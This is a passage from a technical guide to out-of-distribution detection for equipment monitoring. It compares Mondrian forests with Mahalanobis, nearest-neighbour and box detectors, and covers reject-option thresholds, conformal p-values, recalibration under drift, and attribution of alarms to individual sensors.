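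Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested the effect of pulling each class together more strongly during training. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, adding a penalty for distance from the class centre improved accuracy but lowered the average OOD AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. The drop is small, and tight clusters can also help detection when an unfamiliar input falls between them, though they hurt it when the input falls inside one.

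### Networks that preserve distance

Several methods try to prevent collapse by limiting how much a network can distort distances. If two inputs are a distance d apart, these methods aim to keep the distance between their features between K₁d and K₂d, where K₁ and K₂ are positive constants. A mapping with this property is called bi-Lipschitz. The lower limit rules out collapse. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that the upper limit keeps the features from changing too much in response to meaningless changes in the input, such as pixel noise.

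Residual networks make both limits easy to meet. Each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x and outputs x + g(x). Spectral normalization shrinks the block's weights so that the corrections for two inputs differ by at most c times the distance between the inputs, with c below 1. The outputs then differ by between (1 − c) and (1 + c) times that distance.

The guarantee weakens with every block. With c = 0.5 and ten blocks, the network could still shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size or stretch it 58-fold. The guarantee also fails when a layer makes the image smaller, as layers in most image networks do. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) proves that, under mild conditions, residual blocks still preserve distances between blurred versions of their inputs. For the camera, that could mean detecting a missing cover but not a hairline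 crack.

Limiting only the last part of a network is easier but doesn't solve the problem, because that part can't separate two photographs that reach it with the same features. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) takes this approach for vision transformers and acknowledges that the limit doesn't extend to the whole network.

The results are mixed. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) observes that earlier methods using distance or density in feature space had not matched deep ensembles (several separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged), and suggests feature collapse as one reason. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) provide more encouraging evidence in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They compared 17 methods on 13 tables with 4 to 21 features, and generated the targets themselves, so they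 could calculate how uncertain each prediction should have been. In half the tasks, the outermost fifth of the input space had no training data.

The two methods that came closest to the correct uncertainty were SNGP, which combines spectral normalization with a Gaussian process output layer, and a Gaussian process applied directly to the table, without a network. Learned features are therefore hardly necessary for a pump with 20 sensors, and the benchmark doesn't show how well SNGP would do on photographs.

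The network also shouldn't preserve every difference between images. Two photographs of the same bearing under different lighting can be far apart in pixels, and a network that kept this difference would leave the forest with the problem the network was meant to remove. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) proposes that features should preserve differences in meaning. That is the right goal, but no formula measures the difference in meaning between a worn bearing and a fault nobody has photographed. The team can at least stage a few faults, such as a blocked lens or a missing cover, and check whether the resulting features differ from those of ordinary images. A simple check on the raw image, such as its average brightness, will catch some unfamiliar inputs that the network maps close to familiar ones.

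### Simpler detectors on the same features

Nearest-neighbour distance and Mahalanobis distance, both computed on the learned features, are alternatives to a Mondrian forest here. This version of the Mahalanobis distance is measured from the nearest class average instead of the overall average. All classes share one covariance matrix, which describes how features vary around their class averages.

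Yahiaoui and colleagues propose a method that is more similar to the forest. It divides each class into clusters of similar images and draws an axis-aligned box around each cluster. One version of the score adds up the distances by which an image's features fall outside the nearest box, which is exactly η. Another counts the features that fall outside their limits. With many classes, both versions work better when the score is averaged over the classes, weighted by the network's probability for each.

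The table gives the AUROC for the averaged count and for three older detectors on the same residual networks. ImageNet refers to the 1,000-class version.

| Training images | OOD images | Network's confidence | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.907 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.906 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.778 | 0.694 | 0.824 | 0.887 |
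| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.803 | 0.587 | 0.802 | 0.800 |
| ImageNet | far | 0.852 | 0.743 | 0.902 | 0.951 |
| ImageNet | near | 0.760 | 0.554 | 0.711 | 0.786 |

The boxes did well on far-OOD images, which is the best evidence so far that η is a useful score on learned features. On near-OOD images they gained little or nothing over the network's own confidence. SCALE, which adjusts the network's activations, beat them on ImageNet, scoring 0.965 on far-OOD images and 0.814 on near-OOD images. The boxes also came from clustering similar images, whereas a Mondrian tree gets its boxes from random cuts, and nobody appears to have measured how much that difference hurts detection.

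The choice of network can matter more than the choice of detector. Replacing the residual network with a vision transformer raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on near-OOD ImageNet tests from 0.554 to 0.790.

Müller and Hein studied this variation across 44 ImageNet models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of ordinary images and measured the share of OOD images that went unflagged. These are the results for one of the better models, ConvNeXtV2-B:

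| OOD images | Network's confidence | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 60.1% | 59.0% | 53.8% | 46.9% |
| NINCO (near) | 41.4% | 40.9% | 30.3% | 22.4% |
| Textures (far) | 47.4% | 32.9% | 30.4% | 26.5% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 24.6% | 16.5% | 9.4% | 7.8% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 8.7% | 6.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Normalization improved the Mahalanobis detector on 41 of the 44 models. At a false-alarm rate of 5% on ordinary images, it cut the average share of OOD images missed from 42.5% to 34.9%, the lowest for any of these detectors. Nearest neighbours missed 48.9%.

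*COMBOOD* (2026) reports the opposite ranking, with nearest neighbours ahead of the Mahalanobis distance on both near- and far-OOD images. Differences in the networks and in normalization could easily explain this, so a team should try both detectors on its own network. *MahaVar* (2026) suggests also using the variation among an image's distances to the class averages, because ordinary images tend to lie close to one average and far from all the others, while OOD images have no clear nearest class.

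Trees can detect OOD inputs better than the Mahalanobis distance if they are trained with OOD examples. In the study of lung scans, an ordinary random forest trained on network features, with outliers in its training set, reached AUROCs of 0.958 and 0.933 on two sets of near-OOD chest scans. The Mahalanobis detector, which was fitted without outliers, reached 0.873 and 0.845. Both were nearly perfect on scans of kidneys and pancreases. For a team that already has photographs of likely faults, this approach is worth considering before a Mondrian forest, which doesn't use outlier labels to make its cuts.

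### What a Mondrian forest would have to add

A Mondrian forest has no benchmark results to compare with these, so it needs some other advantage over the simple detectors. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues designed it to update exactly and with little computation, but the simple detectors also update exactly. The Mahalanobis detector needs only running totals of the features and of their products, a box detector extends its bounds to include a new point, and the nearest-neighbour detector stores one more list. If the team retrains the network, all the features change and every detector, including the forest, has to start again.

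A fully grown forest needs a lot of memory. With 50,000 photographs and 512 features, each tree has 49,999 internal nodes, and each node stores 1,024 limits. At four bytes per number, each tree takes 205 MB, and 100 trees take about 20 GB. For the same photographs, the nearest-neighbour detector needs 102 MB and the Mahalanobis detector about 1 MB. Reducing the features to 20 components and growing each tree on 256 photographs shrinks the whole forest to about 4 MB. These reductions also make the forest faster to query than a large store of neighbours. *ReMaD* (2026) cites the computation such stores need at prediction time as a reason to avoid them.

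A forest that keeps learning needs a rule for what to do when its memory is full. Khannouz and Glatard (2022), in *Mondrian Forest for Data Stream Classification Under Memory Constraints*, compared five such rules and found that one called "Extend Node" was best for classification. But if boxes stretch to include new points and never divide, they cover more and more empty space, and the forest will flag fewer inputs as unfamiliar. *Dynamic Ensemble Size Adjustment for Memory Constrained Mondrian Forest* (2022), by the same researchers, shows that adding trees can make predictions worse under a fixed memory limit but not without one, presumably because the limit leaves each tree less room to grow.

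The forest's most distinctive advantage on sensor data is that an operator can read why it flagged an input, for example because the temperature was 90 degrees below anything in the training data. On learned features, the equivalent explanation is that feature 217 was 0.4 above its limit, which means nothing to the operator. PCA makes this worse because each component mixes all 512 features. Yahiaoui and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their boxes, whose distances have no direct geometric meaning in the original image.

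For photographs, the normalized Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors are better starting points. A Mondrian forest is worth trying if it will also classify the inputs and must learn new classes as they arrive, or if the features can be named.

### Features with names

A network can learn to score concepts that people choose, such as "rust", "fresh grease" or "cracked seal", and the forest can run on those scores. The forest's cuts and limits then refer to things the technician can check.

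Concept scores usually run from 0 to 1. If the training photographs include both extremes of every concept, no new photograph can lie outside the root's data box, so the forest has to detect unfamiliar photographs by their unusual combinations of scores. Suppose half the bearings score 0.85–0.95 for rust and 0.05–0.15 for fresh grease, and the other half score the reverse. A new photograph scores 0.9 for both, perhaps because someone has greased a rusty bearing to hide its condition. Once a cut on rust has separated the two groups, this photograph lies 0.75 outside the rusty group's box, which has L = 0.2. Its average separation probability there is 79%, and a person can see that this is because it scores much higher for fresh grease than the other rusty bearings do.

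To use named concepts, someone must label them in the training photographs, and the list covers only what that person thought of. If no concept concerns cables, every score may look normal for a photograph of a cable that a rodent has chewed through. Feature collapse can also occur in the network that scores the concepts, and the forest may then produce a clear but false explanation.

The study of lung scans gives a rough idea of how much detection might suffer. It compared learned features with radiomics features, which are predefined measurements of properties such as shape and texture, using the same kind of random forest and the same outlier examples. With the learned features, the forest was better at detecting OOD scans, particularly near-OOD ones. Like concept scores, radiomics features describe only what someone decided to measure. A team that needs both good detection and a readable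 reason could use a Mahalanobis detector on the learned features to flag inputs and a forest on the concept scores to help explain why they were flagged.

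## Setting the alarm threshold and keeping it valid in service

A system that abstains on both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs needs two thresholds. The forest gives a probability that an ambiguous input's label is wrong, so the team can set the first threshold by weighing the consequences of a mistake against those of a refusal. The team has no such probability for unfamiliar inputs, because nobody knows which faults will occur or how often, but it can still set the second threshold to limit how often ordinary inputs raise an alarm.

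### When refusing costs less than answering

Suppose a wrong label costs £200 on average and a technician's visit costs £10. If the highest class probability is p, answering has an expected cost of £200 × (1 − p). Refusing is cheaper when this is more than £10, which happens when p is below 95%. In general, the system should refuse when:

highest class probability < 1 − (cost of a refusal / cost of an error)

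This is Chow's rule. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces most work on the subject back to two papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. The cost of a refusal can vary from input to input, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives this general form. If a visit to a remote pump costs £80, the system should refuse only when the highest class probability is below 60%. With two classes, the highest probability is never below 50%, so refusing is never worthwhile if it costs more than half as much as an error.

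The forest's probabilities have to be accurate only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example where the penalty for a refusal is 0.2 times the penalty for an error. The system answers whenever the probability is above 80%, so it makes no difference whether the value is 88% or 96%.

Errors often have unequal costs. Suppose calling a worn bearing healthy costs £1,000, calling a healthy one worn costs £100, and refusing to answer leads to a visit that costs £20. If w is the probability that the bearing is worn, answering "healthy" has an expected cost of £1,000 × w, and answering "worn" has an expected cost of £100 × (1 − w). The system should therefore answer "healthy" when w is below 2%, answer "worn" when it is above 80%, and refuse in between.

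These cost rules suit only readings that have already passed the early-separation check. Without that check, a 95% threshold would accept the jammed valve as healthy, because the forest gave that label a 98% probability.

### Reading a threshold from the curve

If the forest's probabilities are poorly calibrated, the team can choose a threshold using labelled readings that the forest has not trained on. The team sorts these readings from least to most suspicious, accepts them one at a time, and plots the error rate among the accepted readings against the share accepted.

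Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such curves with a perfect ranking, which would accept every correct answer before any wrong one. In the pump's earlier test, the classifier had 7.6% errors when it answered every reading, so with a perfect ranking it could have answered 92.4% of them with no errors. With the lower of the two thresholds, it answered 85.9% and still had 1.9% errors. Rabanser and Papernot attribute such gaps to overlapping classes, a classifier that is too simple, a poor ranking, small samples, and other causes that include changes in the data. Recalibrating the probabilities does little to close the gap, because it usually doesn't change the ranking. It is still useful for Chow's rule, which uses the probabilities directly.

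The best point on the curve depends on how much worse an error is than a refusal. Moving from the pump's high threshold to its lower one prevented 15 errors and added 88 refusals, so the lower threshold is better if an error is more than about six times as bad as a refusal. That test set contained an unusually large share of broken sensors. If only one reading in a thousand came from a broken sensor, an error would have to be more than about 11 times as bad for the lower threshold to be better.

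A threshold chosen because it looks best on a small sample usually performs worse on new data. If a team fixes one threshold in advance and finds no errors among 59 accepted inputs, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate among accepted inputs is below 5%, since 0.95^59 is less than 0.05. Trying many thresholds weakens this conclusion. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) allowed for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size by dividing the 5% risk of a false certificate equally among them, which raises the requirement to 171 accepted inputs without an error.

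Gogulapati tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with a network that had 92.9% accuracy. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% limit on errors, a threshold on label entropy let the network answer 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. A score that combined entropy, confidence and distance in the network's features let it answer only 80.6%. With 250 calibration images, neither this combined score nor distance alone yielded a certified threshold. The study used one dataset and one training run, but it supports using the classifier's own confidence for ambiguous inputs.

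Such a certificate applies only while the data stay the same. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) extends certificates to shifted inputs, provided that the relationship between inputs and errors is unchanged and no kind of input has become more than B times as common. With B = 3, a system that answered 1% of all inputs wrongly would answer at most 3% wrongly after the shift. A broken cable violates the second condition, because readings of −50 °C never occurred before and no finite B covers them.

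### Conformal p-values

To limit false alarms, the team sets aside n ordinary readings that played no part in growing the forest or choosing its settings, and computes the early separation of each. A new reading then gets a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means that few ordinary readings look as strange as the new one. With 999 held-out scores and a 1% limit, the system flags a reading when p is at most 10/1,000, that is, when at most nine held-out scores are as high or higher. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula with the direction reversed, because low scores indicate outliers in that paper.

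The limit holds if an ordinary new reading is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every order in which the 1,000 readings could have arrived is equally likely. The proof is short:

1. The forest is fixed, so if the readings are exchangeable, their scores are too.
2. If no scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000.
3. The system flags the reading only if its score is among the ten highest, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%.
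4. Ties can only reduce this probability, because the formula counts equal held-out scores against a flag.

The proof works for any score and any distribution of ordinary readings, but it doesn't show that the alarm detects faults. If the program replaced early separation with a random number, the false alarm rate would still be 1%, but the alarm would catch only 1% of faults.

The number of held-out readings limits how strict the threshold can be. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 held-out readings and a 0.1% limit needs 999.

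The 1% is also an average over many possible sets of held-out readings, and a team has only one set. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the true false alarm rate for a single set, which is Beta(10, 990) with 999 scores and a 1% limit. The rate would be between about 0.5% and 1.6% for nine teams in ten, and above 1.5% for about one in 14. A team that wants to be about 93% confident that its rate is below 1% can flag a reading only when at most five held-out scores are at least as high.

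Exchangeability is hard to achieve with sensor data. If the held-out readings all came from one pump on one afternoon, a reading from another pump in July isn't exchangeable with them. The held-out set should cover the same mix of pumps, loads and seasons as the readings in service. Even then, the limit on false alarms applies only to the year as a whole. If all the false alarms fell in the two hottest weeks, the rate in those weeks would be 26%.

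Conformal p-values can also handle both kinds of refusal together. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues compute a p-value for each of the two labels and keep the labels whose p-value exceeds a limit ε. The system refuses an input as novel if neither label remains, since the input is too strange for both classes, and as ambiguous if both remain.

An empty set always counts as an error and a set with both labels never does, so the error rate among single-label answers is (ε − share of empty sets) / share of single labels, rather than ε. With ε = 5%, 1% empty sets and 60% single labels, 6.7% of the answers would be wrong.

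### What no detector can promise

Several proofs rule out a similar general guarantee for the detection rate. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that for practically any score, some OOD distributions trigger the alarm no more often than ordinary inputs do. A score reduces an input to one number, so different inputs can share a score. Suppose ordinary pumps run at 50 °C and 60 °C equally often and both temperatures get the same score. If a fault makes the thermometer always read 50 °C, the distribution of readings changes but the distribution of scores doesn't. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if ordinary and OOD inputs overlap, no test can separate them perfectly, even with exact knowledge of the ordinary distribution.

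In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study whether an algorithm that sees only ordinary data can approach the best possible detector as the data grow. They prove that this can fail even when ordinary and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. For fully connected neural networks, it succeeds without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

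*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result by removing the restrictions on the detector and on how much data it may use. Any finite sample of ordinary data is consistent with too many different boundaries between ordinary and OOD inputs.

They also show which assumptions help. Suppose every faulty reading lies more than 10 °C from any reading a working pump could produce. Their procedure then accepts every reading within 10 °C of a training reading and flags the rest. It never misses a fault, and false alarms become rarer as the training data cover more of the ordinary range. If that range has a known maximum size, the team can calculate in advance how much data it needs.

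This is a good argument for scores based on distance, although the procedure resembles a nearest-neighbour detector more than a Mondrian forest. The assumption also concerns the faults, and it holds for a cable that reads −50 °C but fails for a thermometer stuck at 55 °C. A team therefore has to list the faults it cares about and test each one, because no theorem gives the detection rate.

### A day of alarms

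Suppose the system receives 100,000 inputs a day, 100 of them OOD, and has a false alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 60%.

| | Inputs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |
| OOD | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Only 60 of the 1,059 alarms, or 5.7%, are real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, checking them all would take about 176 hours a day, or 22 people on eight-hour shifts, and those people would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

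For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to be 0.06%. The system would need nearly 1,700 held-out scores before it could raise any alarm at that rate, and several times as many for a stable threshold. The stricter threshold would probably also lower the detection rate.

Grouping the alarms often helps more. Suppose the 100,000 readings come from 1,000 pumps, and all 100 OOD readings come from one pump with a broken thermometer. That pump raises about 60 alarms in the day, and the others average one each. A rule that sends a technician once a pump raises ten alarms in a day would find the fault and ignore nearly all the false alarms. But false alarms can cluster, as when one pump runs hot all day, so the team should test the rule on whole days of ordinary data.

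Bates and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which keeps the average share of false alarms among flagged inputs below a target. The program sorts the day's m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × target/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values.

This procedure needs far more held-out data. With 100,000 inputs and a target of 10%, flagging 60 inputs requires p-values of 0.00006 or less, and therefore about 16,700 held-out scores. With only 999 held-out scores, it would flag nothing unless at least 1,000 inputs scored higher than all of them. It also needs the whole batch before it can flag anything, so it suits a daily review better than an immediate decision to abstain.

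### Learning from flagged inputs

A Mondrian forest can add new readings exactly, but training it on every reading it receives would also add faulty ones, and similar faults would then be scored as familiar.

A single unreviewed update can silence the alarm for a fault. In the earlier example with one thermometer and ten training readings, a reading of −45 °C has an 82% chance of separating by time 1. If the forest first absorbs a reading of −50 °C from the same broken cable, the data box extends down to −50 °C, and the −45 °C reading separates only if cuts fall on both sides of it. Its chance of separating by time 1 drops to 8%. A second reading of exactly −50 °C never separates.

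The robot systems of Narr et al. and Lee et al. reduce this risk by asking a person about uncertain objects before learning from them. In Lee et al.'s system, learning a new object also leaves the networks for other classes unchanged. A Mondrian forest doesn't separate classes this way, because readings of all classes share the same boxes.

An update also invalidates the threshold. The held-out scores came from the old forest, and the new one may score the same readings differently. A safe procedure is to:

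1. Keep flagged readings out of the forest until someone has found the cause.
2. Add readings that turn out to be ordinary, with their correct labels, to the training data. Store confirmed faults in a separate test set.
3. Update a copy of the forest while the old one stays in service.
4. Compute a new threshold from ordinary readings that the copy has not trained on.
5. Run the stored faults and a fixed set of older ordinary readings through both versions, and switch only if the copy does no worse on either.

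*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a language-model system that can abstain and that follows a similar rule for updates. The system changes its model only if accuracy improves on the new data and does not fall under earlier conditions.

If a faulty reading still gets into the forest, the team needs a way to remove it. Random cut forests and the streaming forest that Dickens and colleagues designed can both delete individual points. With an ordinary Mondrian forest package, the team may have to regrow the trees without the faulty reading, so it should record which readings entered each version.

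### Drift and recalibration

Ordinary readings can drift away from the training data as pumps age, summers differ and the company opens new sites. This drift raises the false alarm rate, and the easiest way to spot it is to track the share of readings flagged. The team should compare that share with the share in the first weeks of service rather than with exactly 1%, since the true false alarm rate could have been 0.5% or 1.6% from the start.

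Combining many p-values into one test for drift can cause too many false alarms, because the p-values all depend on the same held-out scores. Bates and colleagues show this for Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, and derive a correction. With no drift and three times as many new inputs as held-out ones, an uncorrected test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one about 20% of the time when the samples are large.

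Only labelled data can reveal drift that doesn't show up in the flags, such as the effect of the new grease mentioned earlier. The team could inspect 200 randomly chosen, unflagged pumps every few months. If it finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the error rate among unflagged pumps is below 1.5%. The same inspections would catch some faults that the monitor missed.

Recalibration should use a random sample of all readings, flagged or not, with confirmed faults removed. If the team instead set a new 1% threshold every month using only the readings that passed the old one, each round would cut off another 1% of the remaining ordinary readings. After 12 rounds, the system would flag 11% of ordinary readings.

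Recent readings make the best held-out set if conditions keep changing, but replacing older readings with newer ones can hide a slow fault. If a thermometer drifts by 1 °C a month, each month's readings look normal compared with the last. Comparing new readings with the original held-out set as well would show that they have shifted, and checking the sensor against a trusted thermometer would show whether the pump or the sensor is responsible.

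### When memory runs out

A forest on a small device eventually has no room for new nodes. The five strategies that Khannouz and Glatard compared for classification also differ in what they do to the data boxes, and so to later alarms:

| Strategy | What the program does with the new reading | Effect on later alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Ignores it | None |
| Count Only | Updates the label counts but not the boxes | None, though label probabilities change |
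| Partial Update | Ignores it if it would have caused a new cut, and otherwise updates counts and boxes | Some boxes grow in trees that draw no cut |
| Ghost | Updates counts and boxes on the way down until it would have caused a new cut | Boxes near the root can grow |
| Extend Node | Updates counts and boxes all the way to the leaf | Boxes grow to include every outlier |

Extend Node is the best of the five for classification but the worst choice for a monitor. Khannouz and Glatard warn that its enlarged boxes also make new cuts unlikely if more memory becomes available later. Stopped and Count Only leave the alarm unchanged, so it does not adapt to new conditions.

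Khannouz and Glatard's program can also free memory by removing leaves, either at random or because they hold few readings or only old ones. This can erase a monitor's record of rare but ordinary conditions. The readings from last year's hottest week may occupy a few small leaves, and if the program removes them, the next hot week will look unfamiliar. Using fewer trees can also help. Under the memory limit they studied, each tree gets shallower as the number of trees grows, and shallow trees may never cut the gaps inside the ordinary data. If the monitor doesn't need to learn continuously, a fixed forest grown on a small sample per tree avoids all these problems.

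### Poisoned records and hostile inputs

Accidental outliers in the training data enlarge the forest's boxes and can distort the scaling. Deliberately planted records would probably do the same, though nobody appears to have tested a Mondrian forest against such poisoning.

Faults in the held-out data raise the threshold. Suppose ten of the 999 held-out readings are faults that score higher than any ordinary reading. A new reading then raises an alarm only if it scores higher than at least one of those ten, so the false alarm rate drops to zero and many real faults go undetected. A sudden lack of false alarms is therefore a warning sign that the held-out data may contain faults. Bates and colleagues assume that the reference data are clean. No calculation on the scores can replace checking where the records came from. The team should restrict who can add records and keep a protected copy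 of the original data and the known faults.

The guarantee limits false alarms only on ordinary inputs, so it does not cover an input that someone has deliberately chosen to look familiar. The result by Zhang and colleagues implies that no score can close this gap for every possible input.

Evaluations show that OOD detectors can fail even when nobody is trying to evade them. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) found that the methods of the time came close to random guessing on realistic, high-dimensional images. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found that detectors trained on altered copies of ordinary images as artificial outliers still failed on certain OOD datasets.

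Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network's features for dogs and cats overlapped. Using networks trained on ImageNet, they also trained a simple classifier on examples of both ordinary and out-of-distribution (OOD) features, an advantage a real detector would never have. Even this classifier could not fully separate ordinary from OOD features on the harder datasets.

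These evaluations used ordinary OOD images, so their results probably overstate performance on hostile inputs. Where someone has a motive to deceive the system, the team needs protection that doesn't depend on how familiar an input looks, such as authenticated sensors, a second instrument that measures the same quantity, and human approval for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

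## Reading the reason for a flag

A technician who receives an alarm wants to know which sensor to check. A program that uses a Mondrian forest can work this out from the numbers it used to raise the alarm, because an input's distance outside the box is a sum with one term for each feature.

### Each feature's share

When the program adds a point to a tree, the cut that separates the point falls on a feature with probability proportional to how far the point lies outside the box in that feature. This is part of the updating procedure that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues published in 2014. If η_d is the distance in feature d, its share of the separation rate at that node is therefore:

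η_d / η

The share is exact. It involves no sampling, and it is the same whether the cut comes early or late.

Suppose the pump has a third sensor, for outlet pressure, which ran from 2 to 6 bar in training. A new reading is 130 °C, 10.6 mm/s and 3 bar. After scaling, it lies 0.80 above the root's data box in temperature and 0.20 above it in vibration, while its pressure is inside the box. The shares at the root are therefore 80% for temperature, 20% for vibration and 0% for pressure.

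Nodes further down can provide more information. Suppose the tree cuts temperature at 70 °C at time 0.30. The training readings above 70 °C all had pressures of at least 3.6 bar, so the new reading is also 0.15 below this node's box in pressure. The tree cuts pressure at time 0.80, leaving a smaller box that ends at 85 °C and 8.6 mm/s. No further cut comes before time 1, the limit for early separation.

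To find each feature's contribution, the program multiplies each branch's weight by the feature's share at that node and adds the results along the path.

| Branch | Weight | Temperature | Vibration | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the root | 25.9% | 20.7% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Above the readings over 70 °C | 32.4% | 22.5% | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| Above the smaller box | 9.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Total | 67.9% | 49.9% | 12.7% | 5.3% |

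Each feature's contribution is the probability that a cut on that feature separates the reading before time 1. The contributions add up to the tree's early separation, apart from rounding. A short explanation of the flag is "This reading was flagged mainly because the bearing is at 130 °C, 40 degrees above the hottest training reading. Vibration is also 1.6 mm/s above its training maximum, and outlet pressure is low for a bearing this hot."

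The shares are exact only for a given scaling. If the engineer had divided vibration by 4 mm/s instead of 8, the reading would lie 0.40 above the root's box in vibration, and vibration's share at the root would rise from 20% to 33%. The distances in original units would stay the same, so the explanation should include them along with the percentages.

Random cut forests choose their cuts by the same rule, and Amazon offers a similar calculation in *RANDOM_CUT_FOREST_WITH_EXPLANATION*, an AWS function for data streams with up to 30 numeric columns. It returns an attribution score for each column, and these scores add up to the record's anomaly score. The function can also report whether a value is unusually high or low. In a Mondrian forest, the side of the box the input is on already gives this direction.

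Amazon's 2021 patent *Artificial intelligence system providing dimension-level anomaly score attributions for streaming data* describes how to calculate such scores from the data boxes at each level of a tree. It also warns that the scores may not indicate causation. A feature may account for 90% of a score when the cause is something no feature measures. If the pump's temperature reading is −50 °C and temperature has a 100% share of the score, the technician would know to look at the thermometer, but a broken cable and a faulty power supply would produce the same explanation.

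### Averaging over 100 trees

The program should average the contributions over the trees and convert them to shares only at the end. Suppose a reading's early separation is 60% in one tree, all from temperature, and 2% in another, all from pressure. The average contributions are 30% for temperature and 1% for pressure, so temperature's share is about 97%. Averaging the shares instead would give each feature 50%, although pressure hardly affected the score. The averaged contributions also add up to the forest's early separation, so together they account for the whole score.

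However, the average loses the context of each cut. In the example, pressure was unusual only among hot bearings. That information comes from the path through one tree, and it disappears when the program reduces 100 paths to three numbers.

The loss is worse when two features are normal separately but not together. Suppose two thermometers on the same bearing always agreed in training, and their scaled readings are now 0.8 and 0.2. Both values are inside the root's box. If the first cut is on the thermometer reading 0.8 and falls between the two values, the input goes to the hotter side, where only the 0.2 reading is outside the box. If the cut is on the other thermometer, only the 0.8 reading is outside. Averaged over all possible trees, each thermometer gets exactly half the blame. A technician might conclude that both are broken, when the input was flagged because they disagree.

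The program can keep some of this information by storing the cuts that led to the heaviest branch in each tree. If many of the branches where one thermometer accounts for the flag come after a cut on the other, the program can name both in its explanation. Showing the most similar training reading next to the flagged one is simpler and often makes the mismatch between the thermometers obvious.

The averages also have random error, so two features with nearly equal contributions could easily switch order if the engineer grew the forest again.

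### Why the forest is not a tree posterior

Mondrian trees contain a Bayesian model of the labels, but calling the forest a sample from a "tree posterior" would be misleading. A posterior over trees would give each possible tree a probability based on how well it explained the training labels. The term could lead a reviewer to read 60 trees out of 100 as a 60% probability.

The forest doesn't support this reading. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues state that their averaging is "ensemble model combination and not Bayesian model averaging". The program places the cuts without using the labels, and it weights all the trees equally, regardless of how well they fit the labels. The regression version also weights them equally. Only the label distributions inside each tree follow Bayes' rule, and the program approximates these for classification.

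In the first worked example, a cut at 57 °C separates the two healthy bearings from the three worn ones, while a cut at 65 °C leaves one worn bearing with the healthy ones. Suppose these cuts give the only two possible trees, the trees are equally likely in advance, and every proportion of worn bearings in a leaf is equally likely too. The probability of the observed labels is then 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 for the first tree and 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36 for the second. By Bayes' rule, the first tree has a posterior probability of 75% and the second 25%. An ensemble that ignores the labels would leave them at 50% each.

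With ten copies of each reading, the odds in favour of the first tree would be about 30 million to 1 instead of 3 to 1. This illustrates another point from the 2014 paper, that with unlimited data a Bayesian posterior concentrates on a single tree, whereas a Mondrian forest still averages many.

An early separation of 68% is therefore a probability over random cuts, not the probability that the sensor is broken or that the forest has the right explanation.

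### Models that do have a posterior over trees

Bayesian CART (1998) puts a prior on decision trees and updates it with the labels. There are far too many trees to list, so the program usually starts with one, proposes small changes such as adding or removing a cut, and accepts each change with a probability that depends on how well the new tree explains the data. It may need many thousands of steps and can get stuck among similar trees. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add that the tree distributions in such models usually lack self-consistency, so the program can't simply extend its existing trees to include a new training point, as a Mondrian forest can.

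Dynamic trees reduce the computation needed for updates by keeping a limited set of candidate trees and reweighting them as data arrive. The 2014 paper compared 100 candidates with a Mondrian forest of 100 trees. The forest was significantly more accurate on handwritten digits, satellite images and letters. Dynamic trees did better on DNA sequences, but the forest was about as accurate when it used only the 60 most relevant features.

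Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) add up the outputs of many small trees and have a posterior over the whole collection. This avoids relying on a single tree, but every posterior sample is a complete set of trees, which requires more computation and storage. Scillitoe and colleagues note that the usual samplers can work poorly on large datasets with many features.

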